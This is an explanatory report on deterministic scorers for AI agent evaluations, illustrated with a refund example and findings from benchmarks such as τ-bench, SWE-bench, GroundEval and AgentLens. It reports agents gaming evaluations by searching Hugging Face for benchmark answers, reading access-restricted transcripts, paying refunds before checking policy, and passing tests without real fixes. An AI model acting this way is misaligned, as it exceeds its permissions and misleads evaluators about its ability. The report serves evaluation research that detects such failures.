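# Choosing scorers for AI agent evaluations, and what scores reveal about failure

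## Agents, logs and scorers

An AI agent evaluation tests how well a language model carries out a task, often over many steps, rather than only how well it answers a question. The model can call tools (to search a database, edit a file or issue a payment) and receives whatever each call returns. It continues until it finishes or something stops it. Software records the run, and a scorer, which is a rule for grading, turns that record into a number or a pass-or-fail verdict. Developers use these scores to compare models, decide whether a product is ready for release, and check whether a recent change broke anything.

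Many scorers are short programs that always return the same verdict for the same record. They cost little to run, and anyone can inspect the rule. Agent benchmarks are published sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), most of them check only whether the final result matches the expected one and then report a pass rate. That is often enough to rank two agents, but a developer whose agent has just failed usually wants to know why, which is harder to get from a scorer.

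### The parts of an evaluation

A task consists of an instruction, a starting situation and a criterion of success. The environment is whatever the agent can act on during the task, such as a shop's database, a folder of code, a web browser or a simulated customer. The tools are the operations the environment makes available.

A language model only produces text, which can include a request to call a tool with certain arguments. A surrounding program, called a scaffold or agent harness, finds the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and has the model continue. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats an evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the model and its harness together, and this report uses "agent" in the same sense. The same model can do well under one harness and badly under another, so an agent's failure may not be caused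 by the model.

The loop of text, tool call and result repeats until it meets a stop condition. Kirgis and colleagues list four: the agent judges that it has finished, reaches a step limit, runs out of time, or hits a cost cap. Runs range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps.

All of this happens inside a second program, the evaluation harness. It sets up the environment, starts the agent, keeps the record, passes the record to the scorer and combines the scores from many runs, usually into the percentage that passed. For example, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness that runs nine benchmarks. It requires only that an agent provide one Python function that takes an input and returns responses. It spreads the runs over hundreds of virtual machines and logs every model call along with its cost.

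### A refund on order 17

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop and asks for a refund on order 17. The agent looks up the order, reads the refund policy, calls the refund tool and replies. The log of that run might look like this:

| Step | Actor | Event | Content or arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | Message | Requests a refund on order 17 | |
| 2 | Agent | Tool call: get order | Order 17 | Lamp, 60 dollars, delivery 9 days ago, card payment |
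| 3 | Agent | Tool call: read policy | Topic: refunds | Full refund up to 30 days after delivery, to the original means of payment |
| 4 | Agent | Tool call: issue refund | Order 17, 60 dollars | Status: OK |
| 5 | Agent | Message | Tells the customer that 60 dollars will go back to the card | |
| End | Harness | Stop | Reason: agent finished | Final database: refund of 60 dollars on order 17 |

One scorer for this task could compare the final database with the expected one and return 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Another might check that the agent read the policy before it issued the refund, and a third might only search the reply for the right amount. These scorers look at different parts of the same log, so they may disagree. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tells a customer their flight is booked, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database,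 regardless of what the agent wrote. In the refund run, if the tool returned "OK" without moving any money, steps 1 to 5 in the table would stay the same and only the last line would change.

The table is a log, and a log is less than the run itself. The full run, the trajectory, takes in the standing instructions given to the model, any reasoning it produced between calls, the complete output of each tool, and every change to the shop's database. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give a formal version for a run of n steps:

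τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Gₙ ⊕ Rₙ

Here C₁ is the opening input, each G is a piece of text that the model generates, each R is the environment's response, and ⊕ means "followed by". In the refund run, C₁ holds the instructions and the customer's request, G₁ is the call that looks up the order, R₁ is the order record, and so on up to the reply in G₄. The paper's definition covers only messages, which suits its token-by-token comparison of runs (a token is a word or word fragment that a model produces in one step). For a refund, the movement of money also matters, so in this report "trajectory" includes changes to the environment that no message reports. Anthropic uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms for the complete record, and calls a scorer a "grader". But records are often incomplete, and a missing field can hide what went wrong, so it helps to have separate words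 for what happened and what the harness recorded.

### Two benchmarks

The refund task is a simplified version of the tasks in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a customer-service benchmark. In each task, an agent with tools, a database and a written policy deals with a customer played by a second language model. For retail and airline tasks, the scorer compares the final database with the expected one and checks that the agent passed on the required information. For telecom tasks, it checks conditions on the final state, such as whether the customer's phone has service again.

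*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covers software repair. The agent receives one of 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects, together with the project's code, and has to write a patch. The scorer applies the patch and runs the task's tests, and the task counts as resolved only if they all pass.

Neither scorer checks how the agent reached its result. The database check comes from the original *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that a reference sequence of tool calls fixes the target state, and a run passes if it ends in an equivalent state. An agent that looked up order 17 four times before refunding it would therefore also pass. SWE-bench likewise lets the agent fix the bug in its own way. Its tests must include at least one that failed before the original developers' fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 further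 tests check that the patch has not broken anything else.

The low scores in the original papers are out of date. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrects many of the series' airline, retail and telecom tasks and adds new ones. Sierra later reported that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the tasks in those three areas at the first attempt. For SWE-bench, the standard version became Verified, a checked subset of 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that subset increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. The original designs are still worth knowing as clear examples of scoring by final state (𝜏-bench) and scoring by tests (SWE-bench).

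### What "deterministic" covers

A scorer is a function. It takes a log L, usually a reference answer R, and settings θ, and it returns a score:

s = S(L, R, θ)

For order 17, L is the table above, R is the expected final database, and θ might include a rounding tolerance and the version of the scoring code. The scorer is deterministic if the same L, R and θ always give the same s. A comparison of two databases easily meets this condition. A language model that reads the log and gives a verdict generally does not, and Anthropic lists reproducibility among the strengths of code-based graders and non-determinism among the weaknesses of model-based graders. If a test in a test suite contacts a live website or depends on today's date, the verdict can change while the log stays the same. The scorer is then deterministic only if the evaluator freezes those conditions and counts them among the settings.

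Determinism is also a weaker property than it may sound, since even a scorer that returns 0 for every log is deterministic. The definition restricts only how the scorer treats a given log, and the agents that produce logs are usually random.

The randomness begins with how a language model writes: it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to draw less probable tokens. At temperature 0 the model should always take the most probable token, so two runs from the same start should be identical, but in practice they are not. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models under two scaffolds and two temperature settings, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. Across ten runs with the same setup, the share of tasks solved differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points from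 worst to best. Setting the temperature to 0 did not help. One model, Qwen3-32B, solved anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% of the tasks at that setting. They attribute this to small numerical differences in the software and hardware that run the model, along with variation in the environment. Two runs typically diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and because every later step builds on the earlier ones, a trivial early difference can lead to a different approach to the bug.

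Results on single tasks vary much more than the spread of a few points suggests. That spread is for an average over 500 tasks, where a task that flips from pass to fail can cancel out another that flips the other way. In the same experiment, DeepSWE-preview under the R2E-Gym scaffold had an average pass rate of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

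Those last two figures are instances of standard measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues proposed, is the probability that all k succeed. For a single task with m runs, of which c passed, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − (m − c choose k) / (m choose k)

pass^k = (c choose k) / (m choose k)

and a benchmark reports the mean over its tasks. Say the agent attempts the refund on order 17 ten times and gets it right seven times. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs. Only one of those picks contains no success, so pass@3 is 119/120, or about 99%. Thirty-five of them contain nothing but successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, about 29%. Each of the ten runs still has its own score of 1 or 0, and the pass rate of 70% is a property of the set. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) the gap is just as plain: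 an agent that operates a computer through its screen solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten tries, and about 36% in all ten.

Average accuracy can also hide whether an agent always fails on the same tasks or fails at random at the same rate, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Their measure of outcome consistency takes the success rate p on each task, computes (2p − 1)², and averages over tasks. An agent that always solves one half of the tasks and never the other half scores 1, while an agent that passes every task half the time scores 0, though both have an accuracy of 50%. Someone looking for the causes of failure can start with what the failed tasks have in common for the first agent, and with what differed between good and bad runs of the same task for the second. Rabanser and colleagues measure trajectory consistency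 separately, because an agent can reach the same result every time by a different sequence of actions.

So a repeatable score is not evidence of repeatable behaviour. Someone could score the log of order 17 a thousand times and get 1 each time without learning anything more about how the agent will respond to the next customer.

### Scoring a saved log

Since the function S needs only a log, a reference and some settings, it can run long after the agent has stopped. *Scoring Workflow*, in the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, describes how to run an evaluation without scoring and score the log later, with the original scorer or a different one. By default, Inspect adds the new score to the log beside the old one so that readers can compare them. The documentation recommends a separate scoring step especially for people still developing a scorer,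 because it avoids the time and expense of generating the model's output again.

Running agents can be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent about 40,000 dollars on 21,730 runs, a little under two dollars each, whereas comparing two saved databases costs almost nothing. They published all of their logs and, with the help of a language model, examined those from four benchmarks. They found behaviour that the scores had not revealed, such as agents searching for the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, instead of solving the task. They also discovered leaked test data in one scaffold, but only after they had paid for the runs. Nobody had written a scorer for these problems in advance, but the saved logs made it possible to look for them afterwards.

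A log can be rescored later only if it contains what the new scorer needs. If the harness in the refund example saves the messages but not the final database, no one can apply the database check next month. Rescoring also can't show what the agent would have done if the policy in step 3 had been different.

Suppose another run on order 17 ends without a refund in the database, and the scorer returns 0. The agent may have misread 30 days as 3. The refund tool may have timed out, or the lookup may have returned the wrong delivery date, in which case the agent applied the policy correctly to bad data. The policy may also forbid this refund, in which case the expected database is wrong. The score is 0 in all of these cases, so the score alone can't be used to determine why the run failed.

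## The main kinds of deterministic scorer

The score of 0 on a failed refund reveals little partly because that scorer checks only the final database. Other deterministic scorers check the agent's calls. To compare these scorers on a single run, suppose the agent handling order 17 looks up the order, refunds 60 dollars to the card, and only then reads the refund policy. The policy allows the refund, so the customer gets the right amount, but the agent paid before checking that it was allowed to.

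A is the agent's calls in order: get order, issue refund, read policy. A* is the reference path, a fixed sequence of correct steps: get order, read policy, issue refund. D is the final database, and D* is the expected one.

| Kind of scorer | What it reads | Rule | Score for this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state comparison | D, D* | 1 if D = D*, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Executable tests | D, tests t₁ … tₘ | 1 if every tᵢ(D) passes, otherwise 0 | 1 |
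| Exact path match | A, A* | 1 if A = A*, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Required calls, any order | A, A* | 1 if A contains every call in A*, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Ordering rule | A | 1 if every refund call comes after a policy call, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Permission rule | A, table of permissions | 1 if the table allows every call, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Partial credit | A, D, list of milestones | Milestones reached ÷ milestones listed | 5/6 |
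| Similarity to successful runs | A, set G of passing runs | Highest value of LCS(A, B) ÷ max(length of A, length of B), over all B in G | 2/3 |

LCS(A, B) is the length of the longest series of calls that occurs in both runs in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the 2/3, we assume that A* is the only successful run on file, and for the permission score, we assume that the agent may issue refunds.

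### Checking the result

Final-state comparison fails a run for any difference between D and D*, even one that nobody foresaw. If the agent had also changed the customer's address, the run would fail. Tests check only the conditions someone wrote down, so they would miss the address change unless one of them covered it. But tests can accept many different end states, which suits software, where two correct patches rarely match line for line.

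A result check can also cover the agent's reply. Yao and colleagues define the τ-bench reward as r = r_action × r_output. The first factor is the database check, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information as a literal string (here, "60"). If either factor is 0, the whole score is 0. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark of 507 business cases that is just as strict, but its test runner also lists which database fields differ. That is more useful to a developer than a bare 0, since a missing refund and a refund of the wrong amount would show up as different fields.

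This kind of scorer can sometimes be used even when the log doesn't include the final database. In *AgentMercury* (2026), which generates simulated businesses for testing agents, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, so an evaluator can rebuild the final state from the starting state and the list of actions, then score it again. Replaying the actions on a live payment service might not reproduce the final state.

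A benchmark's scorer can also change between versions, so the benchmark's name alone doesn't identify it. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), τ²-bench version 0.2.0 scored its retail tasks with a database check and a check for required output. Version 1.0.0, from March 2026, scores 112 of them with the database check plus statements that a language model judges. Only 40 tasks contain such statements, and the verdicts for those 40 are no longer fully deterministic.

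On the late-policy run, a pass from either kind of result check means that the right money moved to the right place, but it isn't evidence that the agent followed the rules. Yao and colleagues concede that under their own reward, an agent might break the policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still score 1.

### Matching a reference path

Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines several ways to compare A with A*. Exact match requires the same calls in the same order and nothing else. In-order match allows extra calls in between, and any-order match ignores order as well. Two further measures give fractions:

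precision = calls in A that also appear in A* ÷ all calls in A

recall = calls in A* that also appear in A ÷ all calls in A*

The late-policy run scores 3/3 on both precision and recall, since neither depends on order. If the agent had also looked up order 18 by mistake, precision would fall to 3/4 and recall would stay at 3/3. If it had never read the policy, precision would be 2/2 and recall 2/3. So low recall points to a missing step and low precision to an extra one, but only relative to the path the evaluator chose.

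The any-order pass means that the agent read the policy at some point. It does not mean that the policy influenced the payment, and here it could not have. The exact-match failure means only that the two sequences differ somewhere. A harmless second lookup of order 17 would also score 0.

That strictness is useful in some settings. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, recommends call matching for workflows that require particular calls in a particular order, and for regression tests, which check that an update has not altered behaviour on established cases. In a regression test, a changed sequence is worth knowing about even if it is harmless.

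### Rules about order and permission

An ordering rule states one requirement and leaves the rest of the path open. To check such rules, *AgentLTL* (2026) represents each call as four items: the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position in the run. "Policy before payment" then becomes

for every i with name(aᵢ) = issue refund, there is a j < i with name(aⱼ) = read policy

*VIGIL* (2026), a system for checking agents against written rules, has a construct for rules that allow one event only after another has happened.

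The ordering rule is stricter than it looks. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) points out that "before" requires more than a mere sequence. Suppose the agent looks up the order, tries to refund it and gets an error, then reads the policy and refunds the order successfully. In-order match passes this run because the three reference calls occur in the right order and the failed attempt counts as an extra call. The ordering rule fails it because the agent first tried the refund before reading the policy. An evaluator who cares only about completed refunds can apply the rule only to refund calls that returned "OK".

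An agent can also satisfy the rule by doing nothing, because a run with no refund call has no payment that the policy must come before. Developers therefore need to check the result as well.

For the late-policy run, the rule gives a more specific result than any other scorer in the table. It shows that the agent issued a refund at its second call without having called the policy tool, but not why. The agent may have forgotten the policy or misread its instructions. If those instructions already contained the refund policy, the tool call was unnecessary and the rule is wrong.

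Some scorers do return a label that resembles a reason. AG2's *Scorers*, the documentation of another agent framework, describes one named "failure attribution". It detects and labels crashes, missing final answers and tool errors without using a language model. None of these occurred in the late-policy run. Classifying subtler failures, such as a wrong answer or an agent repeating the same steps, requires a language model. Even a correct "tool error" label doesn't show whether the tool was broken or the agent sent it bad arguments.

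### Partial credit

A pass-or-fail result check gives the same 0 to an agent that crashed at the first step and one that completed every step except sending the money. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, reasoning that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer does meaningfully better than one that fails immediately.

There is more than one way to add up the parts. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for agents that gather information on the web and turn it into documents, divides a task into C checkpoints. Checkpoint j has Sⱼ steps, of which the agent gets kⱼ right. Besides full success, the benchmark reports three kinds of partial credit:

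share of checkpoints completed = (number of checkpoints with kⱼ = Sⱼ) ÷ C

average share per checkpoint = (1/C) Σⱼ kⱼ/Sⱼ

share of all steps = Σⱼ kⱼ ÷ Σⱼ Sⱼ

The refund task could have two checkpoints. The first is preparation, which has two steps: looking up the order and reading the policy before paying. The second is the refund itself, which has four: choosing the right order, refunding the right amount, using the original card, and stating the right amount in the reply. The late-policy run passes one of the two preparation steps and all four refund steps. Its full-success score is 0. Its partial score is 1/2 if the evaluator counts completed checkpoints, 3/4 if they average the checkpoint scores, and 5/6 if they count completed steps. These partial scores differ only because of how the evaluator groups the steps.

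Some schemes also mark certain steps as critical. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, discusses a rule from an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2, under which failing one critical step sets the whole score to 0. PPT-Eval rejects the rule because it gives 0 to attempts that made real progress. That objection is fair for slides, but a shop that forbids payment before a policy check may well want to give 0 to an agent that skips the check.

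When steps have a fixed order, partial credit can show roughly where a failure occurred. In the robot laboratory tasks of *SciHorizon-eLab* (2026), no control program completed "Transport and Mix" in more than 3.3% of attempts, but the step-level score reached 42.5%. The programs often completed the early operations and failed later, which the success rate alone would have hidden. The total alone can still mislead, because missing any one step gives 5/6, whether it was the policy check or the amount in the reply. For a similar reason, AG2 advises limiting each scorer to one question, because when a combined check fails, the developer cannot tell which part failed.

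### GroundEval: scoring the evidence behind an answer

In some tasks, an answer can be true and still unacceptable. For example, an agent asked what Morgan could have known about a customer on March 5 might answer correctly, but from a report dated March 12. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) presents a deterministic scorer for such cases. It needs a log of events in an organisation, the documents those events produced, an access policy that lists which roles may read which systems, and a configuration file that declares which types of event belong together. The scorer uses these to derive the correct answer and the evidence the agent should consult.

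It generates three types of question. Perspective questions ask what a person could have known at a given date, so the ground truth depends on that person's role and on the documents that existed by then. Silence questions ask whether something happened, such as whether someone wrote a report after an incident. If the log contains no such event, the correct answer is no, but the agent must also have searched the places where the report would be. Counterfactual questions ask whether one event led to another. The two events must share an identifier, such as a ticket number, and not just occur close together in time.

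Each run then gets two scores. The answer score compares the agent's structured answer with the ground truth. The trajectory score compares its recorded searches and document fetches with the required evidence and the limits on access. GroundEval combines them as

S_adj = (w_a × S_answer + w_t × S_traj) × (1 − v)²

where v is the rate of access and date violations over all tool calls. The answer counts for 0.4 on Perspective questions, 0.5 on Counterfactual and 0.3 on Silence, and the trajectory makes up the rest. The squared factor makes violations expensive: at a rate of 50%, the combined score falls to a quarter.

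Flynt tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 96 questions about a simulated company with 72 people and 22,530 events, and reports one case of each type in detail. In the Silence case, the agent said that a wiki page had not been created, but the page existed and the agent had never fetched it. It scored 0 for the answer, 0.273 for the trajectory and 0.191 overall. Two language models that saw only the question and the agent's reply rated the reply 0.9 and 0.85. These judges had neither the log nor the correct answer, so the comparison is weak, but it illustrates how convincing an unsupported reply can look.

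In the Perspective case, the agent was asked whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The correct answer was no, because her role has no access to meeting transcripts. The agent fetched transcripts anyway and answered yes, reasoning that Patty had attended a meeting with both colleagues. GroundEval counted seven access violations and gave 0 for the answer, 0.384 for the trajectory and 0.230 overall. The overall score equals 0.6 × 0.384, so it shows no sign of the (1 − v)² penalty, although the averages do show it, with the Perspective score dropping from 0.468 to 0.359. Flynt attributes the failure to the agent confusing attendance at a meeting with permission to read its transcript. That is plausible, but it relies on the agent's stated reasoning. The violation count establishes only that the agent opened records outside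 Patty's permissions.

In the Counterfactual case, the agent fetched the ticket for an incident. The ticket listed the chat thread that linked the incident to the event in question, but the agent did not open the thread and concluded that there was no causal link. It scored 0.062 for the answer, 0.637 for the trajectory and 0.350 overall.

All three answers were wrong, so a plain answer check would have failed these runs too. GroundEval also shows where each run went wrong: the page never fetched, the forbidden transcripts, and the unopened thread. None of the detailed cases shows a right answer from invalid evidence, which is the problem that motivates the framework. The averages are also a little puzzling, because the model scored higher without the records. With access to them, it scored 0.063 on Counterfactual answers and 0.359 on Silence answers. Without them, it scored 0.220 and 0.487.

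Flynt limits GroundEval to failures that show up as violations in the evidence path, such as accessing forbidden material, using later documents, or claiming something is absent without a proper search. Flynt deliberately excludes failures of style, persuasion, creativity and subjective quality. GroundEval also cannot check information that reached the agent without a recorded call, such as text already in its prompt.

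### AgentLens: comparing runs with known successes

GroundEval needs somebody to state what counts as valid evidence. A good process for software repair is harder to define in advance, so Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, derive it from runs that passed. They collected 2,614 runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, with eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of these tasks, 47 had at least five passing runs, enough to build a reference. Those 47 tasks account for 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

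First, fixed rules label each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (bookkeeping and planning). The label depends on earlier steps, so reading a file is usually exploration, but rereading it after editing it is verification. The program then merges five passing runs of the same task into a graph. The runs share nodes where they begin the same way, and the graph branches where they take different approaches. The program treats some different-looking steps as equivalent, such as two search commands with similar terms. The graph used to score a run never includes that run.

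The comparison has four parts. Alignment measures whether the run visits the graph's steps in roughly the right order, and coverage measures how many of them it visits at all. Temporal profile compares the mix of exploration, editing and checking in the first, middle and last thirds of the run with the mix in the reference. Coherence looks at how the run moves between phases:

coherence = forward moves ÷ (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries ÷ all transitions)

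A run with six forward moves, two backward moves and four blind retries among twelve transitions scores 6/8 × 8/12 = 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 100, the combined score is

f = 0.20 × alignment + 0.15 × coverage + 0.30 × coherence + 0.35 × temporal profile

Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights on a separate set of 278 runs so as to separate passes from failures as well as possible.

They call a run a lucky pass if it passes the tests but scores poorly on process, because it repeats failed edits, skips verification or does things out of order. By their count, 122 of the 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) were lucky. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. In one GPT-4.1 run, the agent made a one-line fix at step 6, saw the tests pass at step 43, and then spent 57 more steps looking through the same folders.

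The 10.7% figure depends on a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. AgentLens sorts passing runs into tiers using a second score, which has different components, including 10 points for passing. But the cutoff of 47 comes from the first score, where it best separated passes from failures in the separate set. Sahoo and colleagues also don't test whether lucky passes are less repeatable than other passes, so "lucky" describes only what a run looks like.

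A few of the passes may instead come from a problem with the tests, the environment or the log. The task with the most lucky passes, 16, is to fix a bug in the Python library `requests`. According to the paper, one passing run on that task only wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and another explored for 34 steps without editing anything. At least one test should fail on the unrepaired code, so neither run should have passed.

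Sahoo and colleagues measured how well the process score f separates passing runs from failing ones. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the 47 tasks, f reached 0.766, so it misranks roughly a quarter of such pairs. A simpler method, which scores a run by its similarity to the closest known success, did better, at 0.805. The argument for the graph is that it also shows where a run left the known paths, which the simpler method does not.

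### Is an unusual run a faulty one?

The AgentLens results are good evidence against treating distance from known successes as a fault. About 53% of the passing runs had low structural overlap with the reference but were coherent and well ordered, and a scorer based on alignment alone would have marked them down. Sahoo and colleagues also classify 15 of the 122 lucky passes as valid solutions that differ from the reference. Without those 15, the lucky-pass rate is 9.4%.

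The distance also depends partly on which models supplied the reference runs, because a model tends to score slightly higher when its own runs are included. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the graphs without any runs from the model they were scoring, quality scores fell for seven of the eight models, by up to 3.8 points out of 100.

Some apparent signs of bad process do not distinguish failures from successes. Blind retries occurred in 46.0% of passing runs and 44.9% of failing ones. Cyclic patterns, in which the agent keeps returning to the same actions, were a better sign, occurring in 33.6% of passing runs and 44.5% of failing ones. A low similarity score is therefore a reason to read the log, but a developer needs more direct evidence to call the run faulty, such as a missing test run or the same failed edit four times in a row.

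### Outcomes or process

The main argument for scoring only outcomes is that most tasks can be done correctly in many ways. Anthropic found that checking for a specific sequence of tool calls makes tests too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches the designers did not anticipate. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a fixed tool sequence on complex tasks. The AgentLens figure of 53% indicates the size of the problem for one coding agent.

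The argument for scoring process is that some harm doesn't show up in the final state. Looking up another customer's order or misstating the refund policy changes nothing in the database, so a final-state comparison cannot detect either. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined τ-bench runs by three models for problems of this kind. They checked whether the agent respected the customer's wishes, answered every question, obeyed the policy, described it accurately, reported data faithfully and did what it claimed to have done. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes failed at least one of these checks.

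Those percentages are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5, one of the three agents under test, also made the judgments. A success also had to pass all six checks. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of clean runs on each check, independently, it would reject about 26% of them, which is close to the bottom of the reported range. The researchers reviewed 131 cases by hand, and errors of that size would not easily explain the top of the range. It seems safe to conclude that a substantial number of τ-bench passes contain violations, but the exact share is probably unreliable.

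The objection that many paths are valid is strongest against reference paths and much weaker against rules. GroundEval specifies which evidence the agent must check and which records are off limits, and accepts any sequence of steps within those limits. "Policy before payment" works the same way. The agent can look up order 17 once or four times and word its reply however it likes, and it breaks the rule only if it pays before checking the policy.

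## What a score keeps and what it discards

A score of 0 on order 17 could have several causes. Other deterministic scores can also leave the cause of a failure unclear, and we can work out when with a short argument.

### The collision argument

Once the evaluator fixes the reference answer and settings, a deterministic score depends only on the log L, so we can write it as S(L).

Suppose two runs have the same score, so that S(L₁) = S(L₂). Let g be any method of diagnosing a run from its score alone, such as a lookup table, a statistical model or an experienced engineer. Then g gives both runs the same diagnosis, g(S(L₁)) = g(S(L₂)), because its input is the same.

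Finally, suppose the two runs failed for different reasons. Since g gives the same diagnosis for both, it is wrong about at least one of them. A method that guesses at random can't be certain of being right about both either, because if it names the first reason with probability q, it can name the second with probability at most 1 − q.

If two runs fail for different reasons but get the same score, no rule based only on the score can always identify the cause. Such a pair is a collision, and collisions are easy to find with pass-or-fail scorers. Kirgis and colleagues describe one coding agent that fails because of a minor syntax error and another that fails by deleting an entire Git branch (a separate line of work in a code project). Both score 0, as does a model that refuses the task, although it may have been able to do it.

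Collisions are common because most scorers in use return only a few different values, often just two. *STRIDE* (2026), which proposes training models on written feedback, argues instead that collisions are inherent in single-number rewards because a chain of reasoning has far more dimensions than one number. That isn't quite right, because a number can have as many digits as we like, enough to encode a whole log.

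### A hundred failed refunds

How much a score discards depends on the scorer and on the mix of causes. Suppose an agent has failed 100 refund tasks like order 17, and someone has checked by hand why each one failed. Assume each run has exactly one cause of failure, since what counts as a cause is a harder question. In 40 runs, the agent refunded the wrong order. In 30, it chose the right order but misread the policy and refunded the wrong amount. In 20, the refund tool returned an error before any money moved. In the last 10, the agent did everything correctly, but the expected database listed the wrong amount.

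Two simple scorers could look at these runs:

| Cause | Runs | Did the agent pay out money? | Did it refund the wrong order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Misread policy | 30 | Yes | No |
| Tool error | 20 | No | No |
| Correct but wrongly graded | 10 | Yes | No |

A developer who knows this mix but sees only "fail" should guess "wrong order" every time, and will be right in 40% of runs. With the payment check, the best guess is "wrong order" for the 80 runs with a payment and "tool error" for the 20 without, which is right in 40 + 20 runs, or 60%. With the wrong-order check, the developer gets all 40 "yes" runs right and should guess "misread policy" for the other 60, which is right in 30 of them, for a total of 70%.

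Together, the two checks split the runs into 40 that refunded the wrong order, 20 that paid nothing, and 40 that refunded the right order. The developer now guesses correctly in 90% of runs and is wrong only on the 10 that the agent handled correctly.

Those 10 runs get the same score as the 30 policy misreadings, because the first check returns "yes" and the second returns "no" for both kinds. Changing the weights cannot separate them. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the weighted total is w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 0 = w₁ for all 40 runs. A more elaborate formula cannot separate them either, since its inputs are identical.

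The developer needs a new distinction, such as whether the agent paid the amount the policy allows. This check has to calculate the amount from the policy. A check against the expected database would find a mismatch in all 40 runs, including the 10 where the expected database is wrong.

### When one scorer is better than another

*Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (Malacaria, 2011), a computer security paper, studies how much an attacker can learn about a secret by watching a program's output. The theory also fits agent evaluations well, with the cause of failure as the secret and the score as the output.

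A deterministic output sorts all the possible cases into blocks, and the attacker cannot tell apart two cases in the same block. One scorer refines another if it keeps every distinction that the other makes. In symbols, Y refines X, written X ⊑ Y, if

for all runs a and b, Y(a) = Y(b) implies X(a) = X(b)

If Y refines X, anyone who has Y's score can work out X's without looking at the log. For example, a list of the database fields that differ from their expected values refines a pass-or-fail database check, since an empty list means a pass. Using two scorers together gives a combined scorer that refines each of them. Its blocks are the overlaps between a block of the first and a block of the second, which is how two yes-or-no checks produced three groups of refunds.

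Malacaria measures a scorer by the chance of guessing the secret after seeing the output. For one guess, this is

G(X) = Σ (probability of the most likely cause in block B), summed over all blocks B of X

The theorem is that Y refines X exactly when guessing with Y is at least as good as guessing with X, whatever the mix of causes and the number of guesses. If neither scorer refines the other, which one is better can depend on the mix of causes.

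The two refund checks are such a case. Only the payment check separates tool errors from policy misreadings, and only the wrong-order check separates wrong orders from policy misreadings. In the example above, the wrong-order check allowed 70% correct guesses and the payment check 60%. Suppose an update to the agent leaves 10 wrong orders, 30 misreadings, 50 tool errors and 10 grading mistakes. The payment check now allows 80% correct guesses and the wrong-order check only 60%. Using both still gives 90%.

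### The data-processing inequality

Counting correct guesses ignores everything in a block except its most common cause. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that takes account of all of them:

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

For the original refund mix, H(C) is 1.85 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(C;S) = H(C) − H(C|S) is the part of that uncertainty removed by knowing the score.

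| What the developer sees | Right with one guess | Right within two guesses | Bits kept, of 1.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fail" only | 40% | 70% | 0 |
| Payment check | 60% | 90% | 0.72 |
| Wrong-order check | 70% | 90% | 0.97 |
| Both checks | 90% | 100% | 1.52 |
| Both, plus the amount check based on the policy | 100% | 100% | 1.85 |

The payment and wrong-order checks keep 0.72 and 0.97 bits separately, but only 1.52 together. They overlap because an agent that refunded the wrong order must have paid out money. Scorers can also rank differently by bits than by guesses. Malacaria cites work by G. Smith on programs that leak the same number of bits but differ greatly in how easily an attacker can guess the secret on the first try. The second column of the table probably matters more to someone who can investigate only one suspect per failure.

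The data-processing inequality is a general limit on these figures. The cause leaves traces in the log, and the score depends only on the log, so the three form a chain C → L → S. For any such chain,

I(C;L) ≥ I(C;S)

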